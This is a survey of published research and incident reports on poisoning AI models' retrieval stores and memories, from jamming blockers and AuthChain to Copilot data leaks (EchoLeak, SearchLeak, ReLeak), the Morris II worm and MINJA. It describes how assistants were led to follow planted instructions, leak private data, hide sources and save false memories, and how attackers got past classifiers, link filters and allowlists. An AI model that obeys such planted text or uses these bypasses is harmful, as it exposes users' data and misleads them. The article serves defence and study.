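A 2024 study planted one "blocker" document per question to stop the chatbot from answering, and compared three ways of producing it. One was to write an instruction to refuse, which blocked answers to up to 90% of questions but works only on models that follow instructions found in retrieved documents. Another was to have GPT-4 write a passage suggesting that the answer is uncertain or unavailable, which blocked answers to between 1% and 53% of questions.

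The paper's own method uses a blocker document that contains no instruction, and the attacker does not need to know which retriever or model the chatbot uses. A program changes the blocker one token at a time, asks the chatbot the question after each change, and keeps the change if the reply moves closer to a refusal. On six open models with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters, the method blocked answers to 28% to 73% of questions.

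Producing such a blocker took an average of 160 rounds of search with 32 candidate changes in each, or about 5,000 questions to the chatbot, each with a new version of the document in the store. An operator could make this very slow by limiting how often people can ask questions or edit documents. The finished blockers also had an average perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, of 291, compared with 16 for genuine documents, so a simple filter could catch most of them.

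The blockers also worked less well when the question or the model changed. When a user reworded the question, the retriever usually still returned the blocker, but the jamming rate fell to between 2% and 16%. Blockers made for one small model jammed only 0% to 13% of questions on larger models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Shafran and colleagues then optimised blockers directly against three of the commercial models and jammed one to three questions out of ten, but ten questions are too few to show much.

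Of the three 7-billion-parameter models that could be compared on a standard safety test, Llama-2-7B was rated the most trustworthy overall but was also the easiest to jam. The suggested reason is that a model trained to refuse anything that might be harmful is easier to push into refusing. Three models are not enough to establish a pattern, but operators should not assume that a high safety score means resistance to this attack.

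### AuthChain: one document that reads well

Changing an answer with one planted document is harder than with five. *One Shot Dominance* describes two main obstacles: models tend to give answers that several retrieved documents support, and answers that agree with what they learned in training. Putting the question at the start of the document, as PoisonedRAG does, also makes the text look unnatural.

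The paper's attack, AuthChain, uses language models to write one fluent document that deals with these problems. The document directly addresses the question, mentions every person, place or event in it, and connects them in a continuous account, so the model answering the question does not have to combine several sources. The document also attributes the false answer to a respected institution and gives it a recent date.

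On 100 questions from each of three collections, AuthChain's success rates were 78%, 82% and 87%, averaged across six models. PoisonedRAG, limited to one document, averaged between 45% and 60%. AuthChain's documents also had less than half the perplexity of PoisonedRAG's, so a filter that looks for odd text would be less likely to catch them.

False documents were much more effective when they claimed official backing. In a separate test, the researchers used questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without any documents, and varied the share of retrieved documents that were correct. When three quarters were correct, GPT-4o gave the false answer in 46.1% of cases if the false document claimed official backing, compared with 2.5% if it didn't.

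It is hard to train a model to resist planted documents without making retrieval less useful, because a genuine official update should override what the model learned in training, and the model often cannot tell it from a forged one.

When three related exchanges came before the question, the attack's success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61%, perhaps because the exchanges contained evidence for the correct answer. The tests used factual questions and public sources, so they provide little evidence about requests for advice or about a company store where somebody reviews new documents.

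AuthChain is one of several attacks that need only a single document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier methods. The attack in *DenialRAG* (2026) is more direct. Its planted document states the correct answer, denies it, and gives a reason for preferring the false one. In a comparison with four other single-document attacks on eight models, it did best on Mistral-7B, but other attacks did better on some models. An operator who tests a chatbot against only one published attack may therefore overestimate its security.

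### Unsafe code from retrieved examples

Programmers use retrieval too, to give a model examples of existing code before it writes new code. Many of these examples come from public repositories. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when some of the examples contain security flaws.

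Their store held about 12,000 functions in C, C++, Java and Python. Each came from a real project in which somebody had found and fixed a flaw, so the researchers had both the safe and the unsafe version. They filled the store with safe versions, added unsafe ones that resembled the programmer's request, and gave the model whichever single example the retriever ranked first. A separate language model then judged whether the new code was vulnerable:

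| Model | Vulnerable code with no planted examples | With one | With nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 29% | 48% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 25% | 44% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 34% | 37% |

Most of the effect came from the first planted example. The retriever returned an unsafe example for 38% of requests with one planted example, and for only 42% with nine. If those requests account for the whole increase in vulnerable code, roughly four or five in ten of them got vulnerable code instead of safe code.

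With keyword search instead of embeddings, one planted example raised GPT-4o's rate only from 27% to 30%. The researchers had chosen the unsafe examples by comparing embeddings, so the keyword search rarely picked them. An attacker who knew the operator used keyword search would presumably choose different examples.

An attacker who could not predict the requests had to plant far more examples. Adding unsafe examples equal to 20% of the store raised the rate to 36% for CodeLlama and 32% for GPT-4o, a smaller effect than one well-targeted example had.

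When people checked the judging model, it was right only 77% to 81% of the time, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The increases are more informative because the same judge scored the code with and without planted examples. Poisoning left the code about as similar to the correct solution as before, so a programmer who only checked whether the code looked right might miss the flaw.

### Which results hold on models from 2025 and 2026

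Most of these experiments used language models from 2024 or earlier. Their age matters less for the first condition than for the second, because a better language model does not change what the retriever selects but might be less likely to accept the text it receives.

The AuthChain tests are the clearest repetition on a newer model, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. AuthChain succeeded 80% to 87% of the time on this model, and single-document PoisonedRAG 57% to 67%. The model was no more resistant than the older ones. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists another attack, which its developers tested on DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. Imitating the format of that reasoning in the planted text made the attack more successful.

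There are no comparable results for *Phantom*, the jamming attack or the code experiments. Their published figures all come from models released by 2024, so results for current products may differ.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested newer models with its own set of 15 poisoning scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 47% of the scenarios with GPT-5.3, 53% with GPT-4o, 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93% with Llama 4. The difference between GPT-5.3 and the older GPT-4o is a single scenario. However, GPT-4o produced unsafe content in 87% of the scenarios, compared with 33% for GPT-5.3 and 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's rate was low because it tended to acknowledge the planted text without passing on its harmful instructions.

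*Architecture Matters* (2026), by contrast, found systems built on Claude markedly more resistant than the rest on RAG Security Bench, a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences. The two results may not conflict, since the tests used different attacks and a model can repeat a planted claim while refusing to give dangerous instructions. Safety training is unlikely to make a model reject a false number of holiday days, because the claim is not dangerous in that sense.

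## From 2024: workplace assistants that leak private files

A planted passage can change what a public chatbot says, and in a company assistant it can also expose private files. Assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot search an employee's mailbox, calendar and documents using the employee's permissions, and they also read messages from strangers. A stranger who gets the assistant to follow an instruction can therefore use the employee's access.

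### Borrowing an employee's access

This is the confused deputy problem that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned about in December 2025. Suppose Bob, a supplier, wants to know how much Alice's company is willing to pay him. He can't log in to the company's assistant, so he emails Alice. When she later asks the assistant to summarise the negotiations, the retriever selects Bob's email along with an internal budget. If the model follows an instruction in the email, it does so with the budget in its context. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* describes a similar case, in which a hostile sender tries to influence both which of the recipient's documents the assistant retrieves and how it replies.

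An ordinary permission check does not stop this. The software confirms that Alice may read the budget, but it does not check whether the person whose instructions the assistant is following may read it too.

Human review can help if the assistant only drafts replies, because Alice may notice her own budget in a draft to Bob. Nobody checks the replies if the assistant sends them by itself. But an attacker may not need a reply, because data can leave in other ways.

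### Willison's three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant:

- the assistant has access to private data;
- it reads untrusted content, meaning text that an attacker could have written;
- it has some way to send information out.

An email assistant meets the first two conditions as soon as someone connects it to an inbox. The third includes less obvious ways for data to get out than a tool that sends email, such as a link that the user might click or an image.

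Images can leak private data because a browser loads them automatically, by sending a request to the server named in the image's address. If the assistant's answer includes an image address with a password in it, the request sends the password to that server, and the server's owner can read it in the log. This works even if there is no image at the address.

Removing any one of the conditions prevents this kind of theft, but the first two are hard to give up. An assistant without private data can't answer questions about the company, and one that ignores outside text can't help with customers' emails. Vendors have therefore usually blocked the assistant from sending data out. Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others, and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, mostly this way.

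The conditions apply only to theft. An attacker who wants to put a false figure in a report needs the assistant to read untrusted content, but doesn't need it to have access to private data or a way to send data out.

### Files that nobody restricted

Companies also worry about over-sharing, a simpler problem that involves no attacker. Suppose the personnel department once saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff, and for years nobody opened it because nobody knew it was there. Then an employee asks the assistant what people in her grade earn, and it finds the spreadsheet. The assistant has respected the folder's permissions, which were mistakenly set to include all staff.

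The remedy is to correct the file's permissions or block the assistant from accessing it. Microsoft (2025) says administrators can use sensitivity labels to control which data Copilot uses, and can stop it from summarising labelled files.

Correcting the permissions would have reduced how much data could be stolen in the attacks that researchers demonstrated on Copilot, but it would not have prevented them, because they took data that the victim was entitled to read. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, which covers the 2026 Copilot attack SearchLeak, similarly argues that a future flaw exposes less if the assistant indexes less.

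### Slack AI and the private channel

An early case involving Slack AI shows how easily people confuse the two problems. Slack AI answers questions about messages in Slack, a messaging service for companies. It searches the private channels a user belongs to and every public channel in the workspace, including those the user hasn't joined.

In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor tested what an attacker could do with an account in the victim's workspace. According to *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, the tester playing the victim saved an API key, a code that works like a password for software, in a private channel. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both messages and replied with a false error message and a link for logging in again. The link's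 address contained the key, which the attacker's server received if the victim clicked.

The attacker never had access to the private channel and did not need to know the key. The answer cited only the victim's own channel, so nothing in it showed that someone else's message had shaped it.

PromptArmor reported this on 14 August. Five days later, Slack called the evidence insufficient and said that all members of a workspace are meant to be able to search public channels. That was true, but it didn't address the reported problem, which was that an instruction in a public message could expose a secret from a private channel.

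PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. Slack (2024) described the circumstances as very limited and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The attack did require an account in the workspace and a click. However, Slack AI had started reading uploaded files on 14 August. PromptArmor thought, but had not tested, that an outsider could now plant instructions in a PDF that an employee might upload.

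### ConfusedPilot: a colleague's false report

An employee can also misuse an assistant to mislead colleagues. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Microsoft 365 Copilot with an invented clothing company. A saleswoman wants the company to close its operations in one region, so she writes a false report of falling jacket sales and shares it with the sales director.

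With only the false report added, Copilot answered the director's question about jacket sales with both sets of figures and links to both documents, which would probably have made him suspicious. The researchers then added a sentence claiming that the false report took priority over all other documents, and Copilot gave only the false figures. A request not to cite the false report, supposedly for privacy, removed the link to it. When they also labelled the text confidential, Copilot refused to discuss the subject, which blocked the genuine report too.

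The comparison distinguishes poisoning from prompt injection more clearly than most experiments do. A false document alone competed with the true one, and the user could see the conflict, but adding an instruction to the false document removed that competition.

Copilot also kept using deleted documents for a while, because its search index was out of date. An attacker could delete the false report while Copilot was still using it, leaving the director with a dead link. The same delay could expose a confidential file that its owner shared by mistake. Even if the owner withdraws the file before anyone opens it, Copilot may already have indexed it.

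RoyChowdhury and colleagues used their own test documents, so no customer was harmed. Their attack required a dishonest employee who could share files inside the company, but the later EchoLeak attack did not.

### EchoLeak: one email for many questions

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, found that a single email from outside a company could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send private data to a stranger. They named the attack EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May, and the researchers published their account in June.

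The victim only had to ask Copilot, at some point, a question that retrieved the email. They did not have to open the email or click on anything.

The attacker does not know what that question will be, and the retriever would rarely select an email about one subject for questions on others. Ravia, who led the research, says the team got round this with one very long email, which they expected Copilot's software to split into passages. They gave each part a different heading, such as a guide to joining the company, personnel questions or taking leave, and repeated the same instructions under every heading. The retriever might then select the part on leave when an employee asked about carrying over holiday, and the part on joining when a new recruit asked a question.

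The researchers first considered a more technical method. They found that adding or swapping characters in a text could shift its embedding a long way while keeping it readable to a language model, so an attacker could make altered copies of one instruction match queries on many subjects. But that works best if the attacker can test the embedding model, and the researchers did not know which one Copilot used. They used headings instead, which work without that knowledge. The *Phantom* attack and the earlier work by Zhong and colleagues optimised text against a particular retriever. EchoLeak shows that the difficulty of doing this protects a real product less than those experiments might suggest. Ravia reports that the email was retrieved for various topics but gives no retrieval rate.

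Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and put it in a web address. Microsoft had several safeguards against this, and the researchers got past each one:

| Safeguard | Its purpose | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Block emails that contain commands for the assistant | The researchers worded the commands as requests to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
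| Link filter | Remove outside links and images from Copilot's answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing them |
| List of permitted image sources | Stop the browser from loading images from unknown servers | The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it was given |
| Source citations | Show the user where an answer came from | The email asked the reader not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons |

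After solving the first two problems, the researchers could make Copilot show a link that leaked data if the victim clicked it. Replacing the link with an image removed the need for a click, but the browser blocked the request. Routing the request through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, got past the block only if the victim had accepted an invitation from the attacker. Routing it through Teams required no action from the victim. The browser contacted Teams, which was on the permitted list, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.

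Two of these failures were ordinary programming oversights. A more complete link filter would have caught the unusual format, and a stricter list would have excluded the Teams service. The classifier is harder to repair because a request to collect project files for compliance is normal in an office email, and the wording need not reveal that the sender intends it for a machine. The fix stopped the email from getting data out by this route, but Copilot still read strangers' messages in the same context as private files.

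The attack could take anything in that context, including the chat history and the files Copilot had retrieved. Each answer exposed only what Copilot had gathered for that question, not the company's whole archive.

Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study from George Washington University, also reports no evidence that anyone used the attack outside testing. Victims probably wouldn't have noticed it, because the answer gave no sign of the email and the image would just have looked broken. Microsoft was presumably better able to check, since the data had to pass through its own service.

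Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to take data from a production system. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as such a case, given Willison's 14 earlier cases and the Slack attack. EchoLeak was new in that it didn't require the user to click anything or point the assistant at a hostile document.

Ravia proposed the name "LLM scope violation" for cases where text from outside an organisation makes a model use data from inside it. He argues that naming a more specific flaw helps engineers build more specific defences. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, replies that this is just the original problem of prompt injection. Willison's argument about the cause is stronger, but the new term describes a useful warning sign, because an email that refers to the reader's other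 documents is more suspicious than one that only makes a request.

### SearchLeak: an instruction inside a link

Ignoring outside email would not be enough to make Copilot safe, because the next attacks after EchoLeak used a different route. In January 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft let people create links that opened Copilot with a question already filled in, and Varonis put its instructions in such a link. One safeguard against leaks applied only to the first request, so the researchers got past it by telling Copilot to do everything twice. Enterprise customers were not affected, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

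In June 2026 Varonis showed that the same entry point worked in the business version of Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a link to Copilot's company search on a genuine Microsoft address. When the victim clicks it, Copilot treats the text in the link as the victim's request. In the demonstration, Copilot looked up an email and put its subject line in an image address. Many services put login codes in subject lines.

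Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any web code in Copilot's answers into plain text so that the browser would not act on it. But it did this only when the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so it requested the image before then. The list of permitted sources failed much as in EchoLeak. It included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose image search would fetch a picture from any address it received, including the attacker's.

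SearchLeak put the hostile instruction in a link, not in a stored document, and used retrieval only to fetch the data to steal. A rule that keeps outside email away from Copilot, like the one Microsoft began previewing that month, would not have stopped the attack.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its own scale, but it scored 6.5 on the standard 10-point scale, partly because the victim had to click. EchoLeak scored 9.3. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and, according to The Next Web, said it had no evidence of malicious use. The fix blocked this chain, but Copilot still searches with all of the user's permissions, the access that made it worth attacking. Varonis later reported CoSnitch, another attack that began with a link and could also leave instructions in Copilot's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

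### ReLeak: three more ways out

On 3 December 2026 the team that discovered EchoLeak, now part of the network security company Cato Networks, disclosed three more attacks under the name ReLeak. Like EchoLeak, each began with an email and needed no click. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the researchers used AI agents to write and test the hostile prompts, which suggests that looking for such flaws now takes less human work.

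Copilot had improved enough to reject a direct instruction, but it followed the same instruction when the email presented it as a routine business requirement for completing the user's task. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* quotes the researchers as saying that Copilot then treated the retrieved text "as authority over its actions". Microsoft's injection classifier did not stop the emails either.

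The three attacks differed in how the data left:

| What Copilot produced | What sent the data out | Date of Microsoft's patch |
|---|---|---|
| An answer containing an image | Bing fetched the image's address | 15 November 2026 |
| A Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link | A Microsoft background service that processes saved files opened the link | 11 November 2026 |
| A short program | The program connected to the attacker's server from a sandbox, an isolated area that was supposed to block outgoing traffic | 17 September 2026 |

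The first route repeats SearchLeak's use of Bing. The second is harder to notice by watching the conversation, because the data can leave after the chat has ended, as Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* points out. The third relies on a feature that lets Copilot run code rather than on links or images, so an operator could have removed every outside address from Copilot's answers and still lost data.

The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and the last patch came at least 12 weeks later. Cato said it knew of no affected customers. As with EchoLeak, the patches blocked the routes for leaking data, but attackers could still get some instructions to the assistant. A new feature can therefore bring the problem back, because an instruction that was harmless last year may work once the assistant can create files or run programs.

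### How far Microsoft's layers held

Microsoft does not claim to block every injection, and it divides its defences into two kinds. Probabilistic defences make an attack less likely to succeed. They include instructions to the model, marks that identify outside text, and the classifier that the EchoLeak email got past. Deterministic defences guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does, for example by denying it access to a file or blocking a known way of sending data out. Where these are not enough, Microsoft asks the user to approve the action. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it.

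Microsoft says it designs its products so that even a successful injection does no harm. It also advises developers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to contain it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar position, and the approach is sensible given how models process text.

By this standard, a hostile email that gets past the classifier counts as a failure only if data leaves. Data did leave in tests of EchoLeak, SearchLeak and all three ReLeak routes. Microsoft also said in July 2025 that when somebody reports a flaw, it looks for variants and tries to protect against the whole class. Yet SearchLeak and the first ReLeak attack both used an image request that a permitted Microsoft service passed on, as EchoLeak had a year earlier.

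The list of permitted sources was deterministic and always limited the browser to approved sites. But it did not stop those sites from passing the data on, and a large company runs many services that fetch web addresses for legitimate reasons. A guarantee about one component is therefore of limited use without knowing what the next component does. Stronger designs track where information came from throughout the system, or check permissions before each action.

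Cato's researchers concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak, and the repeated use of relayed image requests supports that conclusion. But the published cases can't establish whether Copilot has become easier or harder to attack, because researchers publish the attempts that work and nobody outside these teams knows how many failed. Copilot also did more in 2026 than in 2025, so there was more to defend. Microsoft fixed all of the flaws behind these thefts on its own servers, without customers having to do anything, and no investigation has found a victim.

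Most of the critics also have something to sell. Aim Security and Cato offer products meant to stop such attacks, and Ravia's report on EchoLeak ends by recommending Aim's. PromptArmor monitors the AI products that companies buy, Varonis is a security firm, and one of the ConfusedPilot researchers also works for the security company Symmetry Systems. These commercial interests are less reason to doubt the flaws, which Slack and Microsoft released patches for, than to doubt the suggestion that another filter is the answer. Willison, who has no such product to sell, is deeply suspicious of such filters.

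### Text that copies itself from mailbox to mailbox

Blocking the routes by which data leaks does little against an attack that spreads through messages and documents people mean to share. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built such an attack in the laboratory and described it in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. They called it Morris II, after a program that spread across the internet in 1988.

The attack starts with an email containing a three-part prompt: one part makes the model follow the instructions, one makes it copy the whole prompt into its output, and one makes it do something harmful, such as listing private details from other emails. The recipient's assistant stores the email. When the recipient later asks for help with another message, the retriever selects the malicious email, and the model writes a draft that includes the prompt and the private details. If the recipient sends the draft,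 the next person's assistant stores it and the process repeats.

The researchers tested this with their own assistant, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used the mailboxes of 20 Enron employees, each with 100 real emails and the hostile one. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails to write a reply or expand a draft, about one in five of the resulting emails contained both the copied prompt and private data. The rate was lower when it wrote emails from a subject line alone.

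That result depends heavily on the size of the mailbox. Twenty emails were about a fifth of each one, so picking them at random would have retrieved the hostile email about as often. Whether a worm spreads depends on how many new mailboxes each infected one reaches:

new infections = (success rate per draft) × (drafts sent to people with a vulnerable assistant)

At a success rate of 20%, an employee who sends 50 such drafts to different people infects ten of them on average, so the worm spreads quickly. Picking 20 emails at random from a mailbox of 10,000 would retrieve the hostile one only 0.2% of the time. The same 50 drafts would then infect an average of 0.1 people, and the worm would die out. An attacker would have to do much better than chance, perhaps by covering many topics in the email, as EchoLeak did.

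The assistants copied the hostile email more reliably than they retrieved it. In a chain of 20 mailboxes where the email was always retrieved, over 90% of attempts worked up to the eleventh mailbox. By the twentieth, 40% to 80% worked, depending on how many other emails were in the context. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate stayed near 100% throughout.

Morris II sends the stolen details to whoever the user is writing to, not back to the attacker, so it suits somebody who wants to embarrass people or spread spam. The details are also visible in the draft, and a user who reads it before sending would probably notice them. Cohen and colleagues proposed a detector that flags drafts that copy too much from the emails they draw on. In the main test, it caught every hostile draft and raised a false alarm on about one ordinary email in 66, but they did not test it against an attacker trying to avoid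 it.

The researchers deliberately avoided real products, so no customers were involved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the work as proof that such a worm is feasible, not that one has been seen on public email systems. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes the setting as synthetic or narrow.

### The Word documents of July 2026

In July 2026, the researcher Håkon Måløy reported in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, on his blog En Klype Salt, that text could copy itself between documents through a widely used product, Copilot in Word. People writing a document with Copilot can attach other files as source material. Måløy found that instructions hidden in one of those files could make Copilot alter the new document and copy the instructions into it.

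He gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has tampered with. The employee attaches it while drafting a financial report, and Copilot changes some of the company's own figures. The report looks normal, so the employee shares it. A colleague later uses it as a source for another report, and the same thing happens again. By then the original file is no longer needed, and the colleague has used only a document from inside the company.

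This attack works without sending data out, because the harm comes from a false figure rather than a leak. It also defeats a rule that trusts internal documents more than external ones, because the hostile text counts as internal once it has been copied into an internal document.

Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March, and Microsoft confirmed it at the end of the month. On 3 April Microsoft released a redesigned editing feature that blocked his original prompt, but within a week he had a new one that worked. On 14 July Microsoft replaced the underlying model with GPT-5.5. The next day he reproduced the attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6. He published on 28 July, after delaying twice at Microsoft's request, and the attack still worked. He described the type of attack but withheld the prompts.

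Måløy's evidence comes from tests, not from an attack on a customer. It is still the most troubling of the Copilot cases in one respect, because patches ended the thefts, but neither a redesigned feature nor a better model was enough here, and Microsoft had no robust fix for the general problem at publication. Måløy advises people to treat outside documents as untrusted, check attachments before giving them to Copilot, and review what it writes before sharing it. The advice is reasonable, but readers can't see the hidden instructions or tell by looking at a sales figure that it has been altered.

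## From 2024: false entries in an assistant's memory

The instructions that Måløy hid in Word documents lasted by copying themselves from file to file. Hostile text can last without being copied if an assistant with persistent memory saves it in its notes about the user.

These notes are a personal knowledge base that the assistant writes itself. An attacker can poison this memory just by getting the assistant to read some text and save a claim from it, whereas poisoning a company's document store requires getting a document into it.

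### One false note, step by step

Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a 2026 article for the security company Forcepoint, follows one false note through an imaginary company's assistant. The attacker publishes a web page about emergency travel bookings, written to rank well in searches. The visible text warns that heavy rain may affect flights. Near the bottom, text that a browser does not display names a fake firm, ABC Travel Support, as the official provider for emergency bookings. The attack then has four steps:

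1. The assistant reads the page during an ordinary task. A separate program strips out the page's layout and passes on all the text, so the model receives the hidden part in the same form as the rest.
2. The assistant saves the claim about ABC Travel Support as a useful fact for future trips.
3. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the user asks what to do. The software retrieves the note because it concerns travel.
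4. The assistant recommends ABC Travel Support, and the user contacts the attacker.

Faizan presents this as a concept, not a real attack. The short program published with the article contains no language model and saves any text that matches a few set phrases. It makes the mechanism clear but provides no evidence of how often a real assistant would save such a claim or act on it.

The attack fails if any of the four steps fails, but once the assistant has saved the note, the last two steps can happen many times. Suppose the note influences one in ten of the answers for which the software retrieves it. If those answers are independent, the chance that it influences at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

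ChatGPT made the third step easier still. The security company Tenable explains that ChatGPT added the user's saved memories to the system prompt, the operator's instructions to the model. A false memory therefore reached the model without having to outrank other text in a search, which a passage planted in a document store must do. It also moved to a more trusted part of the context. The assistant first read it as text from a web page, which the model is supposed to treat only as information, and later received it next to OpenAI's own instructions.

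### Why the advice is hard to trace

The user in Faizan's example never saw the claim, because it was hidden on a page whose visible text was about rain. A month of other conversations followed. The assistant's answer doesn't have to mention the page, since the assistant is now relying on its own notes. If the user opens the list of notes, the entry looks like a company policy that somebody once mentioned.

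When a bad answer comes from a document store, an operator can usually trace it to the document that caused it. A false memory can be harder to trace because it may be only a sentence in the assistant's own words with no source attached, and the attacker may have changed or removed the original page by the time the operator looks for it.

Microsoft (2026) acknowledged this in a June article on protecting AI memory, writing that such attacks are harder to investigate because they take effect outside their original context. Microsoft aims to let security staff follow a memory from the content Copilot read, through what it saved, to the answers the memory influenced. It described a narrower feature as available at the time, a log entry showing when Microsoft 365 Copilot had updated a memory.

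### Rehberger's tests on ChatGPT

The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported this problem to OpenAI in May 2024, soon after ChatGPT's memory feature came out. *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how he tried to plant memories through a Google document, an uploaded image and a web page. The document and the image worked. He could create dozens of false memories at once, and could also delete all the real ones.

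At first, ChatGPT read the web page but did not save anything. Rehberger then found two ways round this, one of which was to include a request on the page for a picture as well as a memory. Neither was reliable, but their occasional success suggested that OpenAI had made the model less likely to save things from web pages and had not blocked the memory tool after the assistant had read outside text.

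OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed, and he had the better argument. A stranger could alter or erase information stored in someone's account, which is an integrity failure by the ordinary definition.

In June 2024 he sent OpenAI a more serious demonstration. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a planted memory that made the ChatGPT app for Mac send everything the user typed, and every reply, to an outside server in all later conversations. It used image requests like those in EchoLeak. OpenAI fixed the app that September, the month the memory feature reached free users, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). The fix blocked the image requests, but web pages and documents could still plant memories.

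Researchers later got past stronger protections. OpenAI had ChatGPT browse the web through a separate model that had no access to the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how a page could get the browsing model to include instructions in its output, which ChatGPT then followed. An attacker could have posted the text as a comment on a popular site and waited for somebody to ask ChatGPT to summarise the page. Tenable first contacted OpenAI in December 2024, and its advisory listed no fix.

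Google restricted its Gemini assistant's use of sensitive tools while it was processing emails or shared documents. OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini’s long-term memory* reports that Rehberger bypassed that restriction too and planted long-term memories.

He then tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, whose memory was on by default. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes one test in which a user asked Copilot to summarise a biography of Albert Einstein. Copilot gave a normal summary and asked whether it had been helpful. Answering either yes or no made Copilot save the attacker's note, so the save appeared to follow from something the user had said. From then on, Copilot leaked passwords that the user typed into it. Microsoft reported the memory flaws as fixed in December 2025.

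### MINJA: planting records by asking questions

In Rehberger's tests, the attacker needed the victim's assistant to read something. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA in which the attacker only asks questions. It works on agents (systems in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks) that keep one memory for all their users. Such an agent stores past questions with the reasoning it used to answer them. When a new question arrives, it retrieves the most similar records and uses them as worked examples.

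One of the agents looks up hospital records. Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under B. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, looks up B, and saves the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the claim each time until it is gone. By then the agent is copying its reasoning from the saved exchanges. The last saved exchange contains a normal question about A and a false explanation of why to look up B. When a nurse later asks about A, the agent retrieves that exchange and follows it.

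The researchers measured the two stages separately:

injection success = (attack questions that produced the false reasoning) / (attack questions asked)

attack success = (later questions answered with the false reasoning) / (later questions asked)

They tested nine pairs in each setting, such as nine pairs of patients:

| Agent's task | What the attack swapped | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
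|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | One patient for another | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Hospital records | One drug for another | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping | One product for another | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping | One product for another | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | The right answer for a wrong one | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | The right answer for a wrong one | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

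Injection success averaged 98.2% and attack success 76.8%. The hospital and shopping agents answered other questions about as well as before, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy would probably have missed the attack.

### What happens when the memory already holds genuine records

MINJA's test conditions favoured the attacker. The shopping and multiple-choice agents started with empty memories, and the hospital agent started with four records. Other users asked questions during the attack, but none mentioned the patient, drug or product the attacker had chosen.

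Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested what happens when the memory already contains correct answers about the targeted patient. They used one pair of patients and one question, about the length of a stay in intensive care, and tried 50 wordings of the attacker's claim. The memory began empty in some runs, and in others it held six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient.

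| Memory before the attack | Most records retrieved per question | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

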